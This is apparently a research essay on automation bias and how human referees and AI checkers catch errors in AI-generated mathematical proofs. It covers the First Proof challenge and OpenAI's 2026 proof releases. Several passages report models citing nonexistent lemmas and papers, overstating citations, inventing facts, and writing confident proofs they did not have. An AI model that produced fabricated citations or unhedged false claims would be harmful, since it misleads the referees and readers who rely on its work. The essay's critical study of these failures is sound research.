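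These results are consistent with the 2023 mammogram experiment. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the AI is wrong, and deliberately made it wrong often, whereas the Swedish trial measured the results of a whole screening system with a good AI. Some radiologists in the trial may well have missed cancers because the AI had marked nothing, but the system found more than enough other cancers to make up for them.

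A journal could accept the same tradeoff if it only cared about the proportion of its papers that are correct. Mathematicians have reason to want more. A missed cancer doesn't make the next patient's scan harder to read, but later proofs use earlier theorems as premises, so one false theorem can undermine many papers.

### Errors that are rarely there

A machine that rarely makes mistakes creates a further difficulty, because people are worse at finding things that seldom occur. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the screens did.

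Radiologists similarly miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. For *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where few images show cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a laboratory session, where half of the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

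People who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner. They also need more evidence before they object, which raises their response criterion. Raising the criterion can be a sensible way to reduce total mistakes. Consider a checker whose ability to tell good proofs from bad is fixed at a d′ of 2, and who wants to minimize the total number of bad proofs passed and good proofs objected to. If half of the proofs are wrong, the best criterion is 0, and the checker misses 16% of the wrong proofs and objects to 16% of the good ones. If only 1 in 20 is wrong, the best criterion is ln(19)/2 ≈ 1.47, and the checker misses 68% of the wrong proofs but objects to under 1% of the good ones.

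That policy treats both mistakes as equally bad. A journal that considers a false theorem much worse than an unnecessary query to an author should want its referees to keep objecting.

The total number of missed errors can still fall as a model improves. Suppose that referees had the radiologists' miss rates. If half of a model's proofs were wrong and referees missed 12% of those, they would let through 6 wrong proofs for every 100 they checked. If 5% were wrong and referees missed 30% of those, they would let through 1.5. A tenfold drop in the model's error rate would therefore produce only a fourfold drop in missed errors.

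Sorting work before people check it changes how often they encounter errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that when an AI sorts mammograms by risk, the higher share of cancers in some reading lists may unconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold. Similarly, if an editor sorted AI-generated proofs by how doubtful they looked, referees might be more alert when checking the most doubtful ones and less alert when checking the rest.

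### What has reduced the bias

One remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this, and wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in only about 7% of assessments. But people who judge first may also resist good advice. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* kept their own answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

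In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had first decided whether two faces matched were sceptical of AI advice that contradicted them, and were no more confident after accepting a correction than when they made a mistake. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues showed 19 veterinary radiologists the AI's advice either from the start or after they had recorded a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. Doctors who judge first can still benefit from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

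Accountability has reduced automation bias in some experiments but not others. In a follow-up to the flight-simulator experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer omission and commission errors. But Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. Most referees are known only to an editor, so it's hard to say how accountable they feel.

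Warnings about particular cases have worked better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial much like the one in Pakistan described above. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score. The researchers calculated the score by averaging ratings from three language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

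The traffic light indicates which recommendations are likely to be wrong, which a general reminder to be careful doesn't do. In this respect it resembles the well-placed hedges in the experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. For proofs, a second model could similarly mark doubtful steps. This would help only if the second model didn't miss the same errors as the first, and referees might still miss errors at steps with a green light.

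### Advice, format and wording

Nearly all of these experiments varied whether the advice was right or whether people had any advice, but did not vary how sure it sounded. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but adds that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, did vary the wording of medical advice, although their 115 participants were members of the public. They judged 15 chatbot answers, some confident and some tentative. Tone had little effect on how much they trusted the advice, while accuracy had a strong effect. But participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, so the experiment was a weak test of whether tone affects trust. The study also didn't vary tone independently of accuracy,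 and everyone saw the answers in the same order.

The closest experiment with doctors, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), varied the format of GPT-4's answers. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or its step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. Neither of the other formats produced a significant gain.

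Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more often when shown a list of five possible diagnoses than when shown step-by-step reasoning or only the answer, although a list shows uncertainty and so might be expected to make doctors more careful. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave that same diagnosis 63% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80% if it wasn't. They followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with only the answer.

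The formats did not contain the same mistakes, however. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases when it gave a list and in 4 when it reasoned step by step, and the extra errors may have been more tempting. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The experiment is a reason to doubt that admitting uncertainty always makes experts more vigilant, but it isn't conclusive.

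Evidence that merely looks supportive may have more influence than format. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians whose first answer was right resisted a wrong AI answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged none of its citations supported it. When they thought at least one did, they resisted in only 8 of 23. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Still, AI proofs often rest a hard step on a cited theorem, and a referee who finds a theorem that looks about right may stop checking.

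### How refereeing compares

A typical referee spends eight to ten hours on a paper, far longer than the twelve and a half minutes the physicians in Pakistan had for each case. But nine hours on a 70-page paper is less than eight minutes a page, and a page of research mathematics can take a day to verify. More time also might not make deference less common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of harmful reversals was about 7% with or without time pressure, though time pressure made the resulting errors larger.

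Doctors also get more feedback than referees. A cancer that screening missed often becomes apparent within a couple of years, which let the Swedish researchers count such cases. The false lemma in Voevodsky's paper went unnoticed for much longer, and most referees never learn whether a paper they passed was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians still struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, but a referee who gets no feedback has little chance of finding out that a particular model deserves less trust.

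A referee can check each step of a proof, and any error must be in one of them, whereas a radiologist can't inspect the steps between a scan and a suggested BI-RADS category. This advantage should make commission errors easier to avoid, provided that the referee does the checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify, so the advantage shrinks as proofs grow longer.

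Professionals who judge a case correctly can still follow a wrong AI output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee radiologists who saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that they categorized correctly themselves, they still followed the AI and chose the wrong treatment plan. A referee might similarly notice that a step doesn't follow and still recommend the paper, assuming that the step had a justification that the proof left out.

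A proof's visible argument is an advantage, but it also means that the advice and the evidence are the same text. Radiologists can read a scan without the AI, and pilots have their instruments, so both can check the machine against something independent. Referees may have an opinion about whether the theorem is true, but a true theorem can have a wrong proof. The pathologists judged their samples before seeing the AI's advice, but referees can't judge a proof before seeing it. The nearest equivalent would be for referees to read only the statement of the theorem, write down where they expect the difficulty to be, and then see how the proof handles it. The mathematician who opened a 70-page paper at page 37 was already doing something similar.

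## The First Proof challenge of February 2026

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, in which they judged AI proofs of results they had already proved themselves. They therefore knew where the difficulty was, which referees usually have to work out as they read. The challenge also led OpenAI to acknowledge that it had at first believed a wrong proof by one of its own models.

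### Ten lemmas and about a week

The challenge began on 5 February, when eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which posed ten questions from their own research. Each question was a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one, with a proof of roughly five pages or less that its author had not yet published. The organisers posted their answers in encrypted form, invited anyone to try the questions with an AI, and released the answers late on 13 February. They set no marking scheme and did not regard the exercise as a benchmark.

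On 4 and 5 February they also tested ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think on the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. A proof nearly identical to the one for the ninth turned out to exist already. The best answer to the tenth needed less computation than the one by Tamara Kolda, who set the question, but it didn't cite the earlier paper that contained its main idea.

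The models' answers were not always so confident. On question 6, ChatGPT said it could not answer and offered a weaker result, which was correct. Gemini claimed to have a proof of the same statement but was very vague about how to finish it. In some attempts at question 2, the models acknowledged that they had solved an easier problem than the one posed.

The organisers also, in effect, asked for a confident style. They told the models in the prompt that each question had an answer, and requested a "rigorous and complete answer" that met the standards of the mathematical literature. Published proofs contain few hedges, so a model that imitates them will write without hedging whether or not it has a proof. The tests therefore don't show how confident the models would have sounded if the organisers had asked them to say where they were unsure.

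### How the wrong proofs went wrong

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not an organiser, followed the challenge closely. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports two faults that Litt's experience illustrates: models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Litt said that students make errors too, but not deliberately.

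The organisers' comments include clear examples of overstated citations. Martin Hairer, who set question 1, had posted a very short sketch of a proof on his website, and ChatGPT cited it as containing a detailed proof. On question 5, several attempts cited lemmas that did not exist, and one attributed the result to a nonexistent paper. A referee will find both kinds of fault quickly by looking up the sources, but will miss them otherwise.

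An answer can also be worthless even if every step is correct. Question 3 asked for a random process that settles into a particular distribution, and ruled out processes whose rules use the formula for that distribution. The models' best answer broke this condition by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for building such a process from a distribution's formula. Someone checking line by line might find nothing wrong unless they remembered what the question had ruled out.

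Question 8 produced the sort of error that Tao calls subtle at first and stupid once found. The question was whether certain surfaces made of flat faces can always be smoothed. The best two AI attempts smoothed the surface correctly near each corner and then tried to join the pieces. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the question, wrote that there clearly had to be a gap, because the proofs contained no discussion of whether the choices made at different corners and edges were compatible, but he had to read carefully to find it. One proof included the false claim that the edges and the corners can be given surrounding regions that don't overlap. These regions must overlap because every edge ends at a corner.

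Abouzaid's first impression, or smell test, worked here because he noticed a missing topic. The quality of the writing had little to do with it. An ordinary referee who had never solved the problem might not have known the topic was missing.

These faults also appeared in *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level questions too. Models almost never abstained, and 10% of their solutions showed basic misunderstandings. A specialist should be able to spot a basic misunderstanding, so these solutions are probably less dangerous than an otherwise competent one with a single false line.

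In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda describes AI answers that look plausible at first but "unravel as one digs into the details", and says it is very tempting to accept them at face value. This is useful testimony about the temptation, though Kolda did check the details.

### OpenAI's proof of problem 2

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts at midnight Pacific time, just as the official answers came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company believed six of the attempts had "a high chance of being correct". Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI still believed this about problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, but it had changed its mind about problem 2 because of the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

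Problem 2 concerns an integral that combines two functions, *W* and *V*, each from a family of functions with certain symmetries. The family for *W* is given. The question is whether it contains a single *W* such that every possible family for *V* has at least one *V* that makes the integral finite and nonzero. The problem is much easier if the solver may choose a different *W* for each family, and mathematicians already know the answer in that case. Some attempts in the organisers' tests proved only this easier version.

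ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's best attempt in those tests got further. It chose a suitable *W* and, like the official solution, reduced the problem to showing that a simpler integral is not zero for some *V*. Showing this is the hard part, because the integral adds up complex numbers that point in different directions and could cancel.

A small example shows how delicate this is. The numbers 1, *i*, −*i* and −1 add up to zero, but rotating them by one, two, three and four fifths of a full turn respectively gives a sum of length √5, or about 2.24. In the simplest case of problem 2, the integral becomes a sum of this type, called a Gauss sum, and knowing that its terms are nonzero is not enough to tell whether the sum is zero.

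ChatGPT tried to prevent cancellation by choosing a *V* for which all the non-zero contributions were equal. Paul Nelson, who set the problem, explained that this cannot be done. The proof cited a "standard Howe-vector existence result" to get a *V* that is zero outside a small region, but that claim is never true. Multiplying the input of *V* by a scalar only multiplies its value by some non-zero number, so if *V* is non-zero at one point, it is also non-zero at every scalar multiple of that point. Those multiples don't all fit in the region.

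This flaw appeared in the organisers' test, which used a different model from OpenAI's submission. OpenAI did not say what was wrong with its own proof or who found the mistake. OpenAI's proof may well have failed in the same place, since Nelson's commentary helped to change the company's mind, but that is a guess. The timing is known only roughly. The company reversed its judgement within six days, and Scientific American's first report on the results already mentioned possible holes in at least one of the six proofs, without naming it. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, lists OpenAI's proof of problem 2 as recognised to be flawed but does not describe the flaw.

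Another AI system, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, did solve problem 2. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that all the experts they consulted accepted its proof. Aletheia took a natural candidate for *V*, rather than looking for one that avoids cancellation, and supposed that the integral was zero for it and all its transformed versions. It then used a Fourier argument to show that, in that case, averaging the candidate over a certain larger group of symmetries would give something non-zero. The problem's definition of the family rules this out, so at least one version must work.

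### Tone, difficulty or haste

OpenAI at first said only that the proofs had "a high chance" of being correct, so its later withdrawal of one is weaker evidence that a confident proof fooled its readers. If "a high chance" means 80%, we would expect about one of six such proofs to be wrong, which matches the one withdrawn. The company's announcement was therefore not obviously overconfident, though the model's proofs may have been.

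Difficulty is probably a large part of the explanation. It takes specialised knowledge to tell whether the integral in problem 2 vanishes, and a reader needs to know the subject well to doubt a supposedly standard result about it. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said the team was particularly pleased with the solutions to problems 4 and 6 because many of its members knew those fields. Both proofs have held up, and Sun counts them as accepted. But as far as the company could tell, three proofs from other fields were also right, so familiarity can't be the full explanation.

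Haste probably also mattered. OpenAI called its work "a fast sprint" and said the process was not as clean as it would have liked. Its account leaves out how long the experts spent on problem 2. Google's records are more informative because Feng and colleagues published both their early and later verdicts on the same proofs.

Less than an hour before the deadline, Feng and colleagues sent the organisers their verdicts on nine proofs by the two main versions of Aletheia. They later reversed three of these verdicts, including the one on a proof of problem 8 that all three experts had judged correct after quick appraisals. When experts read the proof more closely, one found it sketchy in important places, with gaps that were "arguably errors", and Feng and colleagues downgraded it to inadequate. The proof's wording had not changed, so tone can't explain the change of verdict. A confident tone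 could still have made the quick readings more generous, but nobody gave the experts a cautious version for comparison.

The other two reversals went in the opposite direction. Feng and colleagues had guessed, from their experience with AI solutions of such complexity, that a long proof of problem 7 was wrong, but it turned out to be right. They had also marked a correct proof of problem 10 as incorrect after misunderstanding one expert's report. So when experts couldn't check a proof in time, they sometimes assumed it was wrong rather than believing the model.

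The experts were divided over another version of Aletheia's proof of problem 8 even after reading it carefully. Five of the seven called it correct. None found an error, and they essentially agreed about the mathematics, including that some steps were vague. They disagreed about whether fixing those steps required more than minor revisions, much as the mathematicians in earlier studies disagreed about how much an author may leave out.

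OpenAI's procedure had another weakness, separate from tone, difficulty and haste. For some problems the company chose the best of a few attempts, and for some it asked the model to expand or clarify parts of the proof after experts had commented. Making more attempts greatly raises the chance of having a convincing proof to publish, but doesn't make that proof more likely to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt at a hard problem is right 10% of the time, and that hurried experts pass every right attempt and 20% of the wrong ones. A single attempt then has a 28% chance of passing, while the chance that at least one of five passes is 81%. In both cases, a proof that passes has only a 36% chance of being right.

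Difficulty and haste explain the first judgement on problem 2 better than tone does. Experts had little time to check a specialised proof and no answer to compare it with, and they could have missed the same flaw in a heavily hedged proof. Tone may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### The same style in right and wrong proofs

Feng and colleagues published enough of Aletheia's output to compare one version's wording in correct and incorrect proofs. In its correct proof of problem 2, Aletheia wrote that a substitution restricts the integral "strictly" to a certain set and "completely eliminates" a parameter, and both statements are true. In its failed proof of problem 7, which Sun quotes, it described a quantity called the Euler characteristic as "strictly multiplicative", which is false in the generality the proof needs.

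For a finite surface made of flat pieces, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. If one surface covers another twice, each corner, edge and face of the lower surface appears twice in the upper one, so the Euler characteristic doubles. The proof applied this rule to infinite spaces, where it can fail. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the problem, described an infinite space that has Euler characteristic 1, as does its double cover. Many mathematicians say they test doubtful statements on familiar examples, but a referee who tested this rule on a few familiar shapes would find that it worked every time.

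Google's procedure even added polish to the failed proof of problem 7. Feng and colleagues passed Aletheia's answers to a second model instructed to act as a strict reviewer. It rated this proof "fixable", meaning that the approach was sound but needed minor corrections or more rigour. In such cases the model was instructed to write a complete new version, clear and rigorous enough for a journal. The new version still contained the fatal flaw. OpenAI also used ChatGPT to help with the verification, formatting and style of its submissions. When a separate step adds the polish, there is even less reason to take it as a sign that the mathematics is right.

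Other AI checkers accepted the same proof. Sun tested four checking procedures on 21 proofs from First Proof, of which experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. Sun ran each procedure three times and averaged the results, so some of the averages are fractions.

| AI checking procedure | Invalid proofs accepted (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
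| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 |
| Sun's step-by-step method | 0 | 3 |

Sun's method made the checker write out each step in more detail and give a proof or a precise source for every outside theorem. It caught all the invalid proofs, including one based on the Euler characteristic that the other three procedures had repeatedly accepted. It rejected one more invalid proof than the sentence-by-sentence check, but also one more valid proof. A checker could produce that result by being more willing to reject proofs, without being any better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

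Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when the prompt told it to find flaws or gaps instead of asking whether the proof was correct. The model's training data may have included online discussions of these proofs, so the result might not hold for new proofs. The wording of a request might affect human referees in the same way.

SnapJudge, from October 2026, found that AI mathematical style is still detectable in correct AI proofs. Style is therefore better evidence of who wrote a proof than of whether it is right. Referees who notice AI style could check citations and hard steps more carefully, but if they rejected proofs for sounding like an AI, they would reject some correct ones.

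### How specialists caught the errors

The challenge is also evidence that confident proofs do not overwhelm experts. Scientific American reported that, almost as soon as the organisers released their answers, experts were questioning some solutions that had at first seemed credible. The website that collects mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems had already published advice on vetting AI proofs, so part of the community was prepared for confident mistakes.

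Some of the organisers could reject a proof without finding its first false line. Question 4 asked for an inequality relating a quantity for two polynomials to the same quantity for their combination. The inequality holds only for polynomials whose roots are all real. Nikhil Srivastava pointed out that ChatGPT's attempt never used this condition. If the argument had worked, it would also have proved the inequality for polynomials for which it is false. The attempt also considered a key function only for the combined polynomial, not the original two.

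Weinberger used a similar check on problem 7. The AI proofs in the organisers' tests used only two general properties of the spaces. A published example has both properties but does what the proofs claimed to be impossible, so any proof that uses only those properties must fail. Both checks are probably among the best defences against persuasive writing because they don't depend on how convincing the individual steps sound. However, they require a referee who knows the right example or knows which assumptions are essential.

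The early objections are less reassuring about ordinary refereeing, because these readers had the official answers and comments, so they knew which step was hard and sometimes why the obvious approach failed. Referees of a new theorem have no such help. Checking could be hard even with that help. Abouzaid told Howlett that the first round had shown how difficult AI proofs can be to check, since some contained mistakes that no human who knew what all the words meant would make.

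Experts also had a large volume of text to deal with. By March, AI systems appeared to have solved about eight of the ten problems, at least partially. OpenAI's five and Google's six together cover every problem except 1 and 3. But Litt estimated that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

Aletheia gave its readers less to check by returning no answer to four problems. Feng and colleagues designed it to do this because they suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if they were more reliable. Even so, experts found serious problems with three of its twelve candidate solutions: the failed proof of problem 7, the inadequate proof of problem 8, and an answer to problem 5 that used an outdated definition. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems and left outside experts to determine which were right.

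### The second round

The organisers ran the next round themselves between March and June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* reports that they tested four systems on ten new problems, with no human help during the test. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three university teams entered programs that coordinated publicly available models. The systems produced 39 solutions, each at most 12 pages long.

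Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions, with two or three assigned to each. They knew that an AI had written the proofs but not which one, because the organisers had replaced the systems' names with animal names. They gave the greatest weight to correctness, and the organisers told them not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however badly it was written. These instructions should have reduced the effect of bad writing on the verdicts, but they did less to stop good writing from helping a flawed solution get a high rating, since a referee who missed an error would still have thought the solution correct.

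On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed, meaning its solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On two others, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. One solution to a problem about random processes used a new approach that impressed the referees.

The organisers also told referees to count a gap as minor if they were confident that a competent specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. Some solutions were still borderline, which is why the final scores were slightly uncertain, according to Scientific American.

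Each solution had at least two reports, so the referees wrote an average of at least 2.6 each. If they did all the work during their two-day meeting and worked no more than eight hours a day, each spent at most about six hours per solution on average. Refereeing a journal paper usually takes longer, but many papers are also much longer than these proofs. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading AI solutions was "kind of a painful, thankless task".

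Citations were still a problem. Three systems solved the second problem by adapting a published proof by the mathematician who set it. Several of the solutions copied that proof's terminology and even its labels without citing it. According to Nature, the models also made up facts when explicitly told to check their references. A missing citation leaves the referee without an earlier argument to compare the proof with, though it doesn't make the proof wrong.

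The second round measured how well AI systems prove theorems, and the organisers didn't plant errors to measure how many the referees missed. But they published all the solutions and referee reports, so if mathematicians later find a serious mistake in a solution that passed, they can check whether the referees noticed the faulty step and what they thought of it.

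## Checking hundreds of AI results after August 2026

Readers of the First Proof solutions had to find a few correct proofs among thousands of pages of wrong ones. Within six months, the proportions had reversed. OpenAI published ten results on well-known open problems on 1 August 2026 and 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on 6 October. Most of what people have checked so far was right or repairable. Someone who believed all of it would seldom be wrong, so it is tempting to skip the checking and easy to miss the few remaining errors.

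### The ten results of 1 August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers problems in geometry, coding theory, group theory and several other fields. An unreleased model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a version of each argument in Lean. OpenAI said it took responsibility for their correctness.

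Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki organised a review of the results. By 27 August, they had 18 assessments, with at least one for each of the ten chapters. Their summary, *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, gives the favourable verdict mentioned earlier, that no confirmed substantive error remained in a main result.

That verdict is encouraging, but the checking behind it was uneven. Three chapters had only one assessment each. One reviewer of the first chapter recalculated its central constant, about 0.604, but did not claim to have rederived every estimate. The Sienickis also contributed to the reviews they summarised, and couldn't always tell how much an AI had contributed to a review.

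Two of the reviewers' complaints bear on tone. The manuscript's tenth chapter called an optimisation "direct" without showing the steps, and reviewers requested them in the audit. The eighth chapter determines how large a convex body can be if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. Reviewers assessed this chapter twice and found no error. One assessment recommended minor revisions, and the other recommended major ones because several passages were too compressed to verify independently. The word "direct" did not stop reviewers from noticing a gap, but the reports record only the gaps that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often such a word kept reviewers from noticing one.

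Other mathematicians soon began to use the results, which tests them in a different way. The seventh chapter is about lattices, which are regular grids of points in *n* dimensions. It shows that finding the lattice point closest to a given point is hard, even if the answer is allowed to be up to *n*^(1/400) times as far away as the closest point. Song later proved the same for a factor of *n*^(1/8−ε), where ε can be any small positive number. An algorithm that stayed within the smaller factor would also stay within the larger one. Provided that both theorems use the same definitions, Song's therefore implies OpenAI's, and the conclusion no longer depends on whether anyone has read OpenAI's proof properly.

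Song's theorem supports OpenAI's conclusion but does not show that OpenAI's proof is right. Reusing the proof's method tests it more directly. Kun and Thom examined the third chapter's construction of groups that are not "sofic", meaning that finite permutations cannot approximate them, and used it to build new examples. A faulty step is likely to fail when someone tries to use it in a new setting, however confidently the original proof stated it.

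### Objections that were wrong

The audit also shows that suspicion of AI proofs causes mistakes. The sixth chapter concerns two players who play many copies of a game at once. One step requires the average probability of *losing* a copy, among those the proof has not yet assumed they win, to exceed a threshold. The manuscript marks losing with a bar over the symbol for winning. The bar disappeared when software extracted the text from the PDF, and an early review mistakenly objected that the condition was the wrong way round.

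OpenAI's formula had a bar, and the reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. The objection was plausible for the formula without the bar, which may have had a counterexample.

A dispute about the fourth chapter was messier. That chapter disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that an algebra built from a group of a certain kind determines the group. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that a critique appeared within a day, claiming that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique looked machine-generated, and its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some people in the discussion settled the matter for themselves by asking language models which side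 was right.

Four weeks later, the dispute was still open. *A Human Audit* reports that Zhou had independently built a pair of groups that also refutes the conjecture, so the conjecture is false whether or not OpenAI's proof works. However, Zhou's pair does not confirm OpenAI's claim of an infinite family of such groups.

A confident style can evidently make a bad objection more convincing, as it can a bad proof. Mathematicians who have learned to distrust AI proofs may be less wary of an AI-written refutation, particularly if it matches what they already suspected.

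The share of objections that are mistaken also rises as proofs improve. Suppose that 5% of the 372 results contain a serious error, and that reviewers object to 80% of the wrong results and 10% of the right ones. These rates are invented and match those used for cautious wording in the first section. The reviewers would raise about 15 justified objections and 35 mistaken ones. About seven in ten objections would therefore be mistaken, even though the reviewers were fairly good at telling right proofs from wrong ones.

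### The 722 manuscripts of 6 October

OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. They put the number of problems OpenAI posed to the model at about 4,000.

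The published papers were therefore heavily selected. Suppose the model wrote a confident proof for every problem and about 350 were right. If only 19 of the 372 published results were wrong, the selection let through about 1 in 190 of the wrong proofs. The model may well have abstained on most problems instead, which would have made the selection much easier. Either way, the quality of the release is stronger evidence about how OpenAI chose what to publish than about how far readers should trust a confident proof that has not gone through the same process.

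The first errors surfaced within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. The 17 affected papers are 2.4% of the release, and the true share may be higher because nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts in four days.

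Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report by The Verge, states that Lean checks covered 300 results from the 719 remaining manuscripts, or about 42%.

One of these was a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function and the related Dirichlet *L*-functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues mention that someone outside OpenAI had repeated the Lean check. Fukui describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passed a mechanical check in November. That proof further supports the theorem because it implies the part about the zeta function, but it does not cover the Dirichlet *L*-functions.

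Other prominent results had been checked much less. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 groups of papers from the release, lists the headline proofs that it had not independently checked. One claims to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a question known as Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a referee who carefully read only those 62 pages could still accept a false theorem.

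*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), whose author works on related tools, reports that OSVerify, an AI system that looks for errors in proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision.

The eleven may not be typical, and they may not all come from the October release. But if all of them had a mistake that needed fixing, the 17 papers known by 10 October are probably a small fraction of those with repairable mistakes. It also means a review can be right about the theorem and still miss an error in the proof. Anyone who judged the reviewers only by how many theorems survived would overestimate how well they had checked the proofs.

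Repairable mistakes can also have causes that a referee wouldn't expect. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI agent that proved a new result about algebraic groups in 44 minutes, using a theorem from a copyrighted book. Its instructions required it to quote in full every result it used. To avoid reproducing the book, it cited an online survey of the book instead. The survey's version of the theorem left out the part that the proof needed. A referee who looked up the citation would have found a real theorem on the right subject, and might well have checked no further.

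### How much a small effect of tone would matter

When most proofs are right, even a large effect of tone on checking would add only a few missed errors. If 5% of 372 results are seriously wrong, that is about 19 results. If readers miss 20% of them when the wording is cautious and 40% when it is assertive, they would miss about four with cautious wording and about seven with assertive wording. If half of the results were wrong, the same change in wording would raise the number missed from 37 to 74.

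Those three or four extra errors would come on top of any that readers miss because errors are rare, as happened with the radiologists. They may be worth accepting, depending on how tone affects the reader. In outcome A of the first section, assertive wording makes reviewers more reluctant to object, so they miss more errors but also raise fewer unfounded objections, about 11 instead of 35. If the only aim were to make the fewest total mistakes, reviewers would do better with the assertive versions.

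The extra missed errors would outweigh that benefit only if one of them did more harm than about seven unfounded objections. In mathematics it probably does, because an author can often answer an unfounded objection quickly, while a false theorem can mislead people for years. In outcome B, reviewers raise just as many unfounded objections, so there is no benefit to offset the extra missed errors.

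Small error rates matter more when results depend on each other. The sign error in October invalidated three papers, and four other results in the release already cited the one about the zeta function. The same is true within a long proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes Danus, a system in which AI agents prove small facts, another agent checks each one, and later facts build on earlier ones. For one theorem, Danus proved 3,157 facts, and the final proof depended on 499 of them.

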